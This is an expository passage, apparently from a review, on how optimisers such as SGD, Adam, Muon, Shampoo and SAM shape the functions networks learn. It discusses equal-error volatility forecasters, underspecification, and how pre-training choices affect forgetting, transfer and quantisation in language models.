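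They used four architectures: a convolutional network, a transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) made of fully connected layers, and an LSTM, which reads the days in order and carries a memory forward.

Each architecture was trained with SGD, Adam and Muon. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square, and changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, keeps a running average of the gradient matrix, and sets all the nonzero singular values of this average to 1 before taking a step.

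Suppose the first gradient of a 2 × 2 weight matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). The table gives the three updates, without the step size or minus sign, and how strongly each acts along two perpendicular directions.

| Optimiser | Rows of the update | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (3, 1), (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |
| Adam | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

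Adam equalises the entries of the matrix, which here removes one direction entirely, whereas Muon equalises the directions.

For each of the 12 combinations, Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay, then trained 13 networks from different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the test error divided by the variance of the target. Always predicting the target's average would give an error of about 1.

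| Architecture | Adam | Muon | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.5752 ± 0.0012 | 0.5770 ± 0.0002 | 0.5781 ± 0.0040 |
| Convolutional | 0.5747 ± 0.0015 | 0.5758 ± 0.0007 | 0.5905 ± 0.0147 |
| LSTM | 0.5769 ± 0.0026 | 0.5783 ± 0.0018 | 0.5899 ± 0.0203 |
| Transformer | 0.5751 ± 0.0016 | 0.5764 ± 0.0032 | 0.5761 ± 0.0015 |

Ordinary linear regression on the same inputs scores 0.5751, so the networks are hardly more accurate. After correction for multiple comparisons, 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differ significantly in error, including the pair of MLPs trained with Adam and Muon. Equivalence tests show that 45 pairs differ by less than 0.01. Many of the remaining pairs involve convolutional or LSTM networks trained with SGD, whose errors vary widely between seeds.

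### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call situations like this underspecification. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently in use. The pipeline includes the data, the architecture, the optimiser and the method of choosing between models.

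Underspecification can appear even when only the random seed changes. *Certified robustness* is the share of inputs for which a network's prediction provably stays the same under small changes to the input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 per cent in this measure across ten seeds. In an earlier study of 50 seeds on ImageNet, ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 per cent.

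To see how much room equal error leaves, we need a distance between functions. For forecasts, Cortesi and colleagues use the root mean square difference between two predictors over the test observations:

D(f, g) = √[average of (f(x) − g(x))²]

For classifiers, the usual counterpart is the rate at which two networks disagree. Other common measures compare the networks' internals. For example, *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) uses the distance between weights, the rise in loss along the path between them and the similarity of hidden representations. As the rescaling argument showed, two networks can have weights that are far apart and still give the same output for every input.

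With squared error, the distance from the best possible predictor f* has a simple relation to the error:

error of f = error of f* + D(f, f*)²

A network whose error is 0.003 above the minimum is therefore √0.003 ≈ 0.055 away from f*, and two such networks on opposite sides of f* are 0.11 apart. The volatility networks have a mean squared error of about 0.393, so an excess of 0.003 is less than 1 per cent of the total and easy to miss. If the target had almost no noise, the same excess would make up most of the error.

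### More than a change of seed

Two networks trained with the same optimiser also differ if their seeds differ, so the distance between optimisers needs a baseline. Let W_A and W_B be the average distances between runs of optimiser A and between runs of optimiser B, and let C be the average distance between a run of A and a run of B. Cortesi and colleagues define the ratio

R = C / [½(W_A + W_B)]

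For the MLP, W is 0.0400 with Adam and 0.0119 with Muon, and C is 0.0539. The two baselines average 0.02595, so R is about 2.08.

This ratio is partly due to the close agreement among the Muon runs, which lowers the average. Dividing C by the larger baseline gives a stricter ratio of 0.0539/0.0400 ≈ 1.35. This stricter ratio is useful because R can exceed 1 even if the optimisers have no systematic difference. If both sets of networks scattered independently around the same average function, C would be about √[(0.0400² + 0.0119²)/2] ≈ 0.0295, giving an R of 1.14 but a strict ratio of only 0.74. The observed C is much larger than 0.0295, so the average functions of Adam and Muon differ here.

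Across all 12 comparisons within an architecture, R ranges from 1.13 to 2.08. The strict ratio exceeds 1 in nine of them, but its 95 per cent confidence interval lies entirely above 1 in only four.

In a more controlled test, Cortesi and colleagues gave all three optimisers the same starting weights and the same data order. They repeated this with three sets of starting weights for each architecture. The table shows five of the 12 comparisons. The baseline is the larger of the two average distances between runs that used the same optimiser but different starting weights.

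| Architecture | Optimisers | Difference in root mean square error | Distance between predictors | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Adam, Muon | 0.00153 | 0.0548 | 0.0070 | 7.77 |
| LSTM | SGD, Adam | 0.00390 | 0.0866 | 0.0163 | 5.30 |
| MLP | SGD, Adam | 0.00002 | 0.0593 | 0.0178 | 3.34 |
| LSTM | Adam, Muon | 0.00352 | 0.0819 | 0.0624 | 1.31 |
| Transformer | Adam, Muon | 0.00025 | 0.0315 | 0.0311 | 1.01 |

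In 11 of the 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as changing the starting weights did. The exception is the transformer with Adam and Muon, where the two changes moved the predictions almost equally far.

The high ratios depend on the fixed data order. For the MLP with Adam and Muon, the distance between optimisers is nearly the same as in the 13-seed experiment (0.0548 against 0.0539), but the baseline is less than a fifth as large. Much of the earlier variation between runs therefore probably came from data order. If the data were reshuffled for every run, the relative effect of the optimiser would be smaller.

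The test also compares whole training recipes, since each optimiser kept its own tuned settings. Weight decay for the MLP was 0.01 with Adam and 0.91 with Muon, and the convolutional network trained for 7 epochs with SGD but 50 with the others. Training error also differed, at 0.439 for the MLP with SGD, 0.447 with Adam and 0.450 with Muon. Some of the distance may therefore come from explicit regularisation or from how closely each network fitted the data, rather than from implicit bias.

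### How large the differences are

The distances in the controlled test are 5 to 17 per cent of the typical forecast error, which is about 0.627. For two predictors with equal error, the correlation between their mistakes is

ρ = 1 − D²/(2 × 0.627²)

A distance of 0.0593 gives ρ ≈ 0.996, and the full range is 0.986 to 0.999. The networks mostly make the same errors because most of the error comes from events none of them can predict.

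Averaging two such predictors lowers the mean squared error by D²/4, which here is about 0.0009, or 0.2 per cent. An average of three networks, one for each optimiser, did slightly better than any of its members, with a normalised error of 0.5730. The differences between the networks therefore contain a little useful information about the target.

### Response curves and use of the past

Small average distances can hide larger differences on particular inputs. To look for these, Cortesi and colleagues varied one past day's volatility from four standard deviations below average to four above, and kept the other 99 days at their average. The convolutional network had a flatter response to the most recent day when trained with SGD. Training with Adam or Muon gave S-shaped curves, in which an extreme shock raised the forecast less than proportionally.

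Changing the optimiser changed the response curve even after training had converged. Continuing to train an Adam network with SGD moved its response towards the usual SGD curve, and continuing to train an SGD network with Adam restored the bend. Switching from Adam to SGD after 500 steps produced almost the same function as using SGD throughout, so Adam's early steps had not permanently placed the network in a different region.

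Volatile days tend to cluster, so a single shock among 99 perfectly average days is an unusual input. The curves therefore partly describe how the models behave on inputs that are rare in the test data, which is also where underspecified predictors can differ most.

The optimiser also affected which past days the LSTM's forecasts depended on. Cortesi and colleagues estimated each day's contribution with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The LSTM trained with Muon used distant days, the one trained with Adam relied mainly on recent days, and the one trained with SGD relied almost entirely on the latest. With all three optimisers, the convolutional network emphasised the most recent days and those about 63 trading days (roughly one quarter) earlier. The architecture therefore had more influence on which days mattered in the convolutional network than in the LSTM.

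Such attributions are uncertain when inputs are correlated, as in the earlier linear example, where two inputs were always equal and an exact fit could use either. Volatility is similar on neighbouring days, so part of the difference between attributions may have little effect on forecasts.

### The effect on trading

To see whether the differences matter for decisions, Cortesi and colleagues sorted the stocks each day into five groups by predicted volatility and held equal amounts of every stock in a group. The table shows turnover from 2000 to 2024 for the group with the lowest predicted volatility. Turnover is the percentage of the portfolio that has to be replaced each day.

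| Architecture | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 20.8 | 19.0 | 14.9 |
| Convolutional | 16.2 | 19.3 | 18.0 |
| LSTM | 14.8 | 19.6 | 18.4 |
| Transformer | 20.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 |

The highest turnover is 1.41 times the lowest, and 1.58 times in the group with the highest predicted volatility. On the held-out period alone, the ratios are 1.39 and 1.57. The first version of the study reported a ratio of nearly three. The Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's average return by its variability, ranged only from 0.88 to 0.96 in the low-volatility group.

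The returns on these portfolios exclude trading costs, but the differences would matter if costs were included. If replacing a stock costs 0.1 per cent of its value, trading costs reduce the annual return of about 12 per cent by about 1.5 percentage points more for the MLP trained with SGD than for the one trained with Muon.

No optimiser gives the lowest turnover with every architecture. SGD gives the lowest with the convolutional network and the LSTM but the highest with the MLP and the transformer. The highest and lowest figures in the table both come from SGD, so the overall spread reflects architecture as well as optimiser. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the effect of the seed is unknown. This makes it hard to follow Pascanu and colleagues' advice to design optimisers for the solutions they produce, at least if the aim is low turnover.

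### Is width responsible?

The networks trained with SGD had flatter response curves and wider minima. In the first version of the study, the largest Hessian eigenvalue for the MLP was about 112 with Adam and 63 with SGD. For the convolutional network, it was 240 with Adam and 52 with SGD. However, these raw values depend on the scale of the weights, and weight decay differed between the optimisers. Adam can also remain at minima that are too sharp for SGD, because its stability depends on the curvature after it has rescaled the steps.

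Cortesi and colleagues tested the role of the stability limit, 2/η, by training an MLP with SGD for 20 more epochs, either at the same learning rate or at a tenth of it. The lower rate raised the limit from about 40 to 400. Near the end of training, the largest eigenvalue was about 85 at the lower rate and 29 at the original one. The two runs' predictions were 0.055 apart, about as far as those of Adam and Muon in the controlled test, so changing the learning rate can alter the function as much as changing the optimiser.

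The lower learning rate also reduced the training error from 0.441 to 0.432, so the predictions may have changed because the network fitted the data more closely. With Muon, the same cut made the trained MLP less sharp than it was at the original rate. Cortesi and colleagues conclude that stability limits may help to select the function, but they do not claim to have isolated curvature as the cause.

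### Images and language

Volatility forecasting is a favourable case for finding different functions with equal error, because the signal is weak and even a linear model does as well as a network. Where the data determine the answer more tightly, trained networks can agree almost completely. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 transformers trained on a problem in number theory made the same prediction on 99.2 per cent of test cases on average, although their weights were quite different.

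Language models provide the main evidence against a large effect of the optimiser. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters using six optimisers, including Adam and Muon, and compared their losses on different pieces of text. After 10,000 steps, the gap in loss between the smallest Adam and Muon models was consistently close to 0.07 across 20,480 batches, so text that was hard for one was about equally hard for the other. On a scale where 1 means the losses differ only by a constant, all five comparisons with Adam scored above 0.95 after 2,000 steps. However, the models' hidden states grew less alike during training.

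Changing the training data had a much larger effect. When one model learned from web pages and the other from scientific papers or computer code, agreement stayed below 0.95 even if both used Adam. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that pre-training data determine how a model's losses on different data sets relate to each other, while optimisation settings have little influence.

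These results conflict less with the volatility study than they seem to. The volatility networks' mistakes correlate at 0.986 or more, so those networks would also agree by a comparable standard. Zhang and colleagues also found weaker agreement on text unlike the training data, and no clear agreement on random sequences of tokens.

Loss also depends only on the probability of the correct word. Suppose that two models both give the correct word a probability of 0.5. One divides the rest between two other words as 0.4 and 0.1, and the other as 0.1 and 0.4. Their losses are equal, but their predictions differ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages ln(p/q) over the first model's probabilities p, with q the second model's, detects the difference:

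0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.42

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses this kind of measure. It notes that correlations between losses can also understate how similar two models are, since two untrained models have nearly uncorrelated losses even though both predict almost uniform probabilities. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses KL divergence to compare Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Two models whose loss had spiked during training differed clearly from the rest. Both studies varied the seed but not the optimiser.

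Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, compared internal representations and found that with longer training AdamW can match some versions of Dion, an optimiser related to Muon, in language-modelling loss, while the hidden layers still differ in effective rank. But effective rank can change while the function stays the same. If a layer's activations have variance 1 in each of two directions, one common measure gives a rank of 2. Multiplying one direction by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 lowers this rank to 1.02 but leaves the output unchanged. Some features of the representations hardly depend on the optimiser. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that language models trained with AdamW and Muon represent numbers with nearly identical wave frequencies, although how accurately one can read a number's remainder from these representations varies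 with both architecture and optimiser.

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained vision transformers with Muon, Adam and SGD on the same training budget. The Muon model classified corrupted images more accurately than the others, and its average effective rank was 6.9, compared with 1.9 for Adam and 3.4 for SGD. Equal budgets do not ensure equal error, so Muon's advantage may partly reflect better learning of the original task. Ruan and colleagues also prove a theorem about a one-layer classifier, where each class has one feature of its own and one that it shares with related classes. At equal training loss, Muon separates the correct class from its closest rival by a larger average margin than Adam does. This supports an effect of the optimiser beyond faster learning, but only for a linear model with idealised data.

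## Forgetting, transfer and language-model pre-training

The volatility networks in *Same Error, Different Function* had almost equal test error but learned different functions. Other differences between trained networks appear only when someone modifies the networks after training. Developers usually fine-tune a large model, continuing its training on a smaller data set for a particular purpose. Many also round its weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. Fine-tuning can destroy abilities that the network learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), and test error before fine-tuning does not measure how much of what it learned will survive.

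Pascanu and colleagues argue that research on implicit bias has focused too narrowly on accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. In their view, an optimiser can also favour sparse weights, representations with a particular structure, or resistance to forgetting. The architecture determines which functions a network can express, but the optimiser limits which of those functions training can reach. For example, recurrent networks (which read their input step by step) can in principle carry out any computation, but gradient descent may never find some computations because the gradient vanishes.

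### Preconditioners that link weights

A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before each step:

w ← w − ηP∇L(w)

Adam's preconditioner is diagonal, so it rescales each weight's gradient separately. A non-diagonal preconditioner also accounts for how changing one weight alters another's gradient.

Suppose the loss has its minimum at (1, 0) and a Hessian with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Training starts at (0, 0), so only the first weight needs to change. But the initial gradient is −(1, 0.9), so gradient descent moves both weights. With a step size of 0.5, the first step reaches (0.5, 0.45), and after ten steps the second weight is still 0.30. Dividing each entry of the gradient by the matching diagonal entry of the Hessian changes nothing, because both diagonal entries are 1. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the whole Hessian gives a step straight towards (1,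 0), so the second weight never moves.

Pascanu and colleagues call the detour wasteful movement. They suggest that in a network it spreads representations over more directions than the task needs, so learning the next task is more likely to disturb them. In the example, the detour doesn't change where training converges, because the loss has only one minimum. Their argument applies only if the loss has many minima, so that a detour can change the end point, or if training stops before correcting the detour.

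They tested Shampoo, an optimiser with a non-diagonal preconditioner. For a weight matrix with gradient G, Shampoo adds up GGᵀ over the steps in one matrix, A, and GᵀG in another, B. It then moves the weights along

A^(−1/4) G B^(−1/4)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a full preconditioner would have a trillion entries, while A and B together have two million. On the first step, this formula sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to 1, as Muon does. Later steps differ because A and B also contain earlier gradients.

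### Forgetting on MNIST

Pascanu and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, started all three from the same weights in each of ten trials, and stopped training on each version when its test error was lowest. After training on all three versions, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across them. They attribute this to less forgetting, since early stopping had already given each optimiser its best result on each version. In a network with 100 hidden units, the representation learned with Shampoo also had the lowest effective rank.

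The other test compared only Adam and Shampoo. A two-layer network was trained on the digits 0 and 1 for one epoch, then 2 and 3, and so on, without returning to earlier pairs. With Adam, it classified only the final pair accurately, even at lower learning rates. With Shampoo, it lost accuracy on earlier pairs too, but not all of it. Shampoo's features for different digits also pointed in less similar directions than Adam's.

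The results on rank and overlap are hard to reconcile. If the features of all classes point in similar directions, they usually have a low effective rank, so reducing the overlap should tend to raise the rank. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon, a close relative of Shampoo, led to a higher effective rank in vision transformers than Adam or SGD. Non-diagonal preconditioning therefore does not always produce low rank, and low rank may not be why Shampoo forgot less. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a methodological contribution.

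### A preconditioner that favours sparse weights

Their other example starts from power-propagation, an existing method that replaces each weight θ by φ|φ|^(α−1), where φ is the trained parameter and α is greater than 1. Small weights then change slowly, so training relies on weights that are already large. Pascanu and colleagues instead propose keeping the original weights and multiplying each gradient by |θ|^β. By the chain rule, the two methods match for small steps when β = 2 − 2/α, up to a constant factor in the step size.

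The first section's linear model, which has to fit the answer 10 at the input (1, 3), shows the effect. Gradient descent from near zero reaches weights close to (1, 3). If both weights instead start at 0.01 and β = 1, then with very small steps the logarithm of the second weight grows three times as fast as that of the first, and training ends at an almost sparse solution near (0.07, 3.31). All exact fits in this model have the same Hessian, so the preconditioner changed which function training selected without any difference in width.

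Pascanu and colleagues acknowledge that changing the parameters could often achieve the same bias as changing the optimiser. Changing the optimiser is more practical when the model already exists, because developers who fine-tune it cannot easily change its architecture but can choose how to train it.

### Equal pre-training loss, different transfer

Language models learn most of their abilities in pre-training, where they predict missing words or the next word in a large body of text. Developers usually compare models by their pre-training loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested whether models with equal loss are equally useful for later tasks.

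They generated text from three artificial sources whose true word probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a model with hidden states, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens (words or parts of words). They could therefore train models until the loss was close to its lowest possible value. For most comparisons, they kept the model fixed and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations. The table gives results for the grammar, where the later tasks were to identify hidden grammatical symbols.

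| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A (%) | Accuracy, task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, normal training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

Adversarial training added an objective meant to make the representations less useful while keeping the pre-training loss low. The lookup table, which represents each sentence by its true word probabilities, has the lowest possible loss and the worst transfer.

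Models at flatter minima, as measured by a lower Hessian trace, transferred better. On a third task, the normally trained transformer had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7 per cent, compared with 19.3 and 50.2 per cent after adversarial training. Among models of different sizes with nearly equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4 to 50.5 per cent. When training continued after the loss had levelled off, the trace fell and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the grammar and 4.0 points on the hidden-state data.

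These comparisons hold the loss fixed but do not isolate the effect of the minimum's width. The adversarial objective directly trained the model to transfer poorly, and a larger model or longer training can improve representations in ways other than widening the minimum.

Liu and colleagues also explain why SGD keeps moving after the loss reaches its minimum. Suppose the next word is "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" otherwise, and the model predicts exactly these probabilities. The gradient with respect to the difference between the two word scores is −0.2 when the word is "yes" and 0.8 when it is "no". Its average is zero, but its variance is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, which is also the curvature of the loss, 0.8 × 0.2. In general, when the predicted probabilities are correct, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian. The noise is therefore stronger at sharper minima,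 and Liu and colleagues proved that SGD slowly drifts along the set of minima towards those where the Hessian has a lower trace.

With a step size of η, the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps for batches of one example, and B times as many for batches of B. For a step size of 0.01, that is about 10,000 steps with single examples and a million with batches of 100. The experiments used AdamW with batches of 4,096, so this theorem may not explain why the trained models became flatter.

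Another theorem connects flatness to useful features in a small transformer without bias terms. The pre-training task is to recover a hidden bracket in a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The network can count brackets with two hidden units, or it can combine many random features whose contributions partly cancel. This cancellation raises the trace, so the flattest solution is the one that counts brackets. Counting transfers to a later task about the imbalance of brackets in arbitrary strings. Wen and colleagues had also found that the flattest solutions generalise in networks without bias terms.

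### Gradient noise when each example appears once

Large language models usually see most of their training text only once. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether small batches still help when training data isn't repeated. They trained a ResNet-18 on five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, a convolutional network on ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 small on web text. Small batches eventually gave a lower test loss when training made repeated passes over a smaller data set, as earlier work had found. With fresh data, large batches gave the lower loss after any given number of steps. The ImageNet run only approximated fresh data, since it used ten epochs of altered images.

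They then asked whether small and large batches lead to different functions. After 60 per cent of a GPT-2 run, they increased the batch size from 64 to 512. The loss dropped quickly and then followed a time-shifted version of the loss curve of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start. They also measured the distance between models' predicted probabilities. After a similar switch, the distance between the switched model and a large-batch model was about the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different random seeds.

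Vyas and colleagues conclude that, with fresh data, gradient noise makes training vary around the path of gradient descent but does not put it on a different path. This limits how far the batch-size findings of Keskar and colleagues apply to language models. Other training choices can still matter, since weight decay improved performance on fresh data.

Their measurements do not contradict Liu and colleagues. The distance they measure is zero between any models that predict the correct word probabilities, even if the models' internal representations differ. Vyas and colleagues also did not fine-tune their models or test them on other tasks. Their GPT-2 runs lasted only about 4,800 steps, too short to reveal a drift as slow as the one in the theorem.

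### Changing the weights after training

Width matters more directly when someone changes the weights of a pre-trained model. The loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, so forgetting, measured as the rise in pre-training loss, is about half the squared distance the weights move times the curvature in that direction.

The rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues is also weaker here. Rescaling a network can change its raw sharpness without changing its test error, but the same change to the weights of both versions can damage the sharper one far more.

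A model can become more sensitive to changes in its parameters as pre-training continues. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on a set of conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower on instruction following and about 2 per cent lower on a question-answering test. The researchers did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

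Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models did steadily more damage as the amount of pre-training increased. Beyond some point, the added damage outweighed the improvement that further pre-training brought to the model without noise. Every model finished with a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate cannot explain the trend.

### Learning-rate decay and rounded weights

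Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits. With 4 bits, each stored number can take only 16 values. Earlier studies concluded that training on more data makes quantisation more damaging. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) trace much of the increase in damage to the learning rate instead. They quantised hundreds of saved versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the damage stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens at a fixed learning rate, then rose sharply when the rate began to decay.

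To separate the effect of learning-rate decay from that of the amount of training data, they trained a 160-million-parameter model and began the decay after different amounts of text. Quantisation did similar damage after each decay, although the total text ranged from about 10 to 100 billion tokens. The Hessian trace was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during decay.

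Comparing peak learning rates gives better evidence about width. Quantising models trained with higher peak rates changed their weights more but raised their loss less. Their advantage therefore cannot come from a smaller change to the weights, though a flatter loss could explain it. However, the learning rate may also affect other properties that make quantisation easier.

Instead of decaying the learning rate, one can train at a constant learning rate and average weights saved during the run. At full precision, a 160-million-parameter model averaged this way performed worse than models trained with decay, but after quantisation to 3 bits it performed better than all of them. The researchers found signs that averaging also leads to wider minima.

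In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared a constant learning rate with several decaying schedules to test how decay affects later training. Each column of the table gives the difference between the constant rate and the best decaying schedule for that column, with task scores in percentage points.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Task score before fine-tuning | Task score after fine-tuning |
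|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |

The constant learning rate did worse on both measures before fine-tuning but better afterwards. In the first of these models, the decaying schedules led to a Hessian trace two to three times as high as the constant rate did, and the correlation between the trace and the score after fine-tuning was −0.709. That correlation comes from only a few schedules, which differ in pre-training loss as well as width. Fine-tuning could also give the constant-rate models some of the reduction in loss that they missed without decay, which would help them whatever their width.

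### Sharpness-aware pre-training

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is the study that comes closest to isolating the effect of width. Watts, Li and colleagues pre-trained language models with 20 to 150 million parameters using either AdamW or SAM, then fine-tuned them on five data sets. They tried many fine-tuning settings for each model to compare forgetting at the same loss on the new data. In a 60-million-parameter model pre-trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by 0.5 after AdamW and by 0.1 after SAM.

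Watts and colleagues also compared models with equal pre-training loss, and those trained with SAM still forgot less. This makes it less likely that SAM helped only because the models learned more slowly and did not reach the sensitive stage that Springer and colleagues describe. The SAM models' performance also fell less after 4-bit quantisation and after random noise was added to the weights, neither of which involves learning a new task.

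They then measured curvature along the direction in which fine-tuning had moved each model. This curvature rose with the amount of pre-training, but it rose more slowly with SAM than with AdamW and was always lower. The quadratic formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, especially after long training with AdamW, so it gives only a rough upper limit. The direction of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model, so the measured curvature is not a property of the pre-trained model alone.

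With these checks, the evidence that width explains forgetting is much stronger than the evidence that it explains test error. However, SAM can also lower the rank of a network's features, so it does not change width alone. A stricter experiment would rescale a trained model, which changes its sharpness but not its function, and then fine-tune the original and rescaled versions in the same way.

Higher learning rates and shorter decay also reduced forgetting. The shortest decay that Watts and colleagues tried, 5 per cent of training, was best for fine-tuning, but 20 per cent gave the lowest pre-training loss. The models in these comparisons differ in loss and training path as well as curvature, so the results are weaker evidence about width than the comparison at equal loss.

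Using SAM only while the learning rate decays preserved much of the benefit and avoided most of the extra computation. Watts and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, by training it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower before fine-tuning, at 42.9 against 43.2. Its score then fell 31 per cent less after training on mathematics problems, 35 per cent less after training to follow instructions, and 40 per cent less after 4-bit quantisation. SAM did not reduce forgetting after training on music texts, although some of its largest gains in the smaller models had been on these texts.

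### Different optimisers at equal loss

Optimisers that do not target sharpness also produce models that differ in tolerance. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimisers until all models of a given size reached the same loss, then quantised the weights and the signals between layers to 4 bits. Accuracy before quantisation was very similar within each size. The table gives average accuracy after quantisation, in per cent, for four of the six model sizes.

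| Optimiser | 125 million | 350 million | 760 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.15 | 49.23 | 59.22 | 62.51 |
| Muon | 45.23 | 47.42 | 50.00 | 47.75 |
| PSGD | 47.39 | 50.09 | 52.11 | – |
| Scion | 46.04 | 49.80 | 53.74 | – |
| Shampoo | 45.68 | 53.93 | 59.26 | 63.88 |
| SOAP | 46.35 | 49.08 | 46.22 | – |

Shampoo had the highest accuracy at every size above 125 million parameters, but accuracy does not capture all the damage. At 500 million parameters (not shown), the quantised Shampoo model also had the highest test loss of the six. Muon did worst at the largest size, although its updates resemble Shampoo's. PSGD and SOAP also use non-diagonal preconditioners, so this type of preconditioning alone does not make a model tolerant of quantisation.

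Vlassis and colleagues found that most of the quantisation error at each layer comes from errors in earlier layers, which the network amplifies. Muon's linear layers amplified errors the most. Small differences in amplification compound. Over 20 layers, growth of 10 per cent per layer multiplies the error by about 7, and growth of 20 per cent by about 38. The usual explanation for quantisation damage is outliers, signals so large that they leave few of the 16 values for the rest, but it fails here because Shampoo's models had the most extreme outliers.

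This experiment controls for loss but does not measure width, and raw sharpness would predict its results poorly. The researchers divided each row of weights by its largest entry before rounding. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 therefore changes the Hessian but not the function the rounded network computes.

Muon tolerates quantisation poorly, but this does not imply that it forgets more. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) reports that, when a model was fine-tuned on several tasks in turn through small added weight matrices, switching the optimiser to Muon matched or beat two methods designed to prevent forgetting. Each Muon update effectively used about 7.0 directions, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for AdamW. Less forgetting therefore came with updates that used more directions, whereas Pascanu and colleagues expected it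 from representations that occupy fewer.

*When Muon Meets Task Interference* (2026) suggests that Muon may forget less because it limits how much each update can change a layer's output. A Muon step of size η changes the output by at most η times the length of the input. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an Adam step that changes every weight by η could change the output by up to 1,000 times that limit. But developers choose a separate step size for each optimiser, so the bound does not guarantee that Muon forgets less in practice.

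Other pre-training choices can improve transfer without targeting width. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine models with a billion parameters each, trained with three levels of weight decay and three learning rates. At each learning rate, higher weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards.

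*Nexus* (2026) introduces an optimiser that favours weights where gradients from different sources of text agree. It aims to bring the minima for the separate sources closer together, rather than to make any one of them wide. A model with 3 billion parameters trained with Nexus reached the same pre-training loss as with standard training, but its loss on unfamiliar data was 0.012 lower and its accuracy on some reasoning tasks was up to 15 per cent higher.
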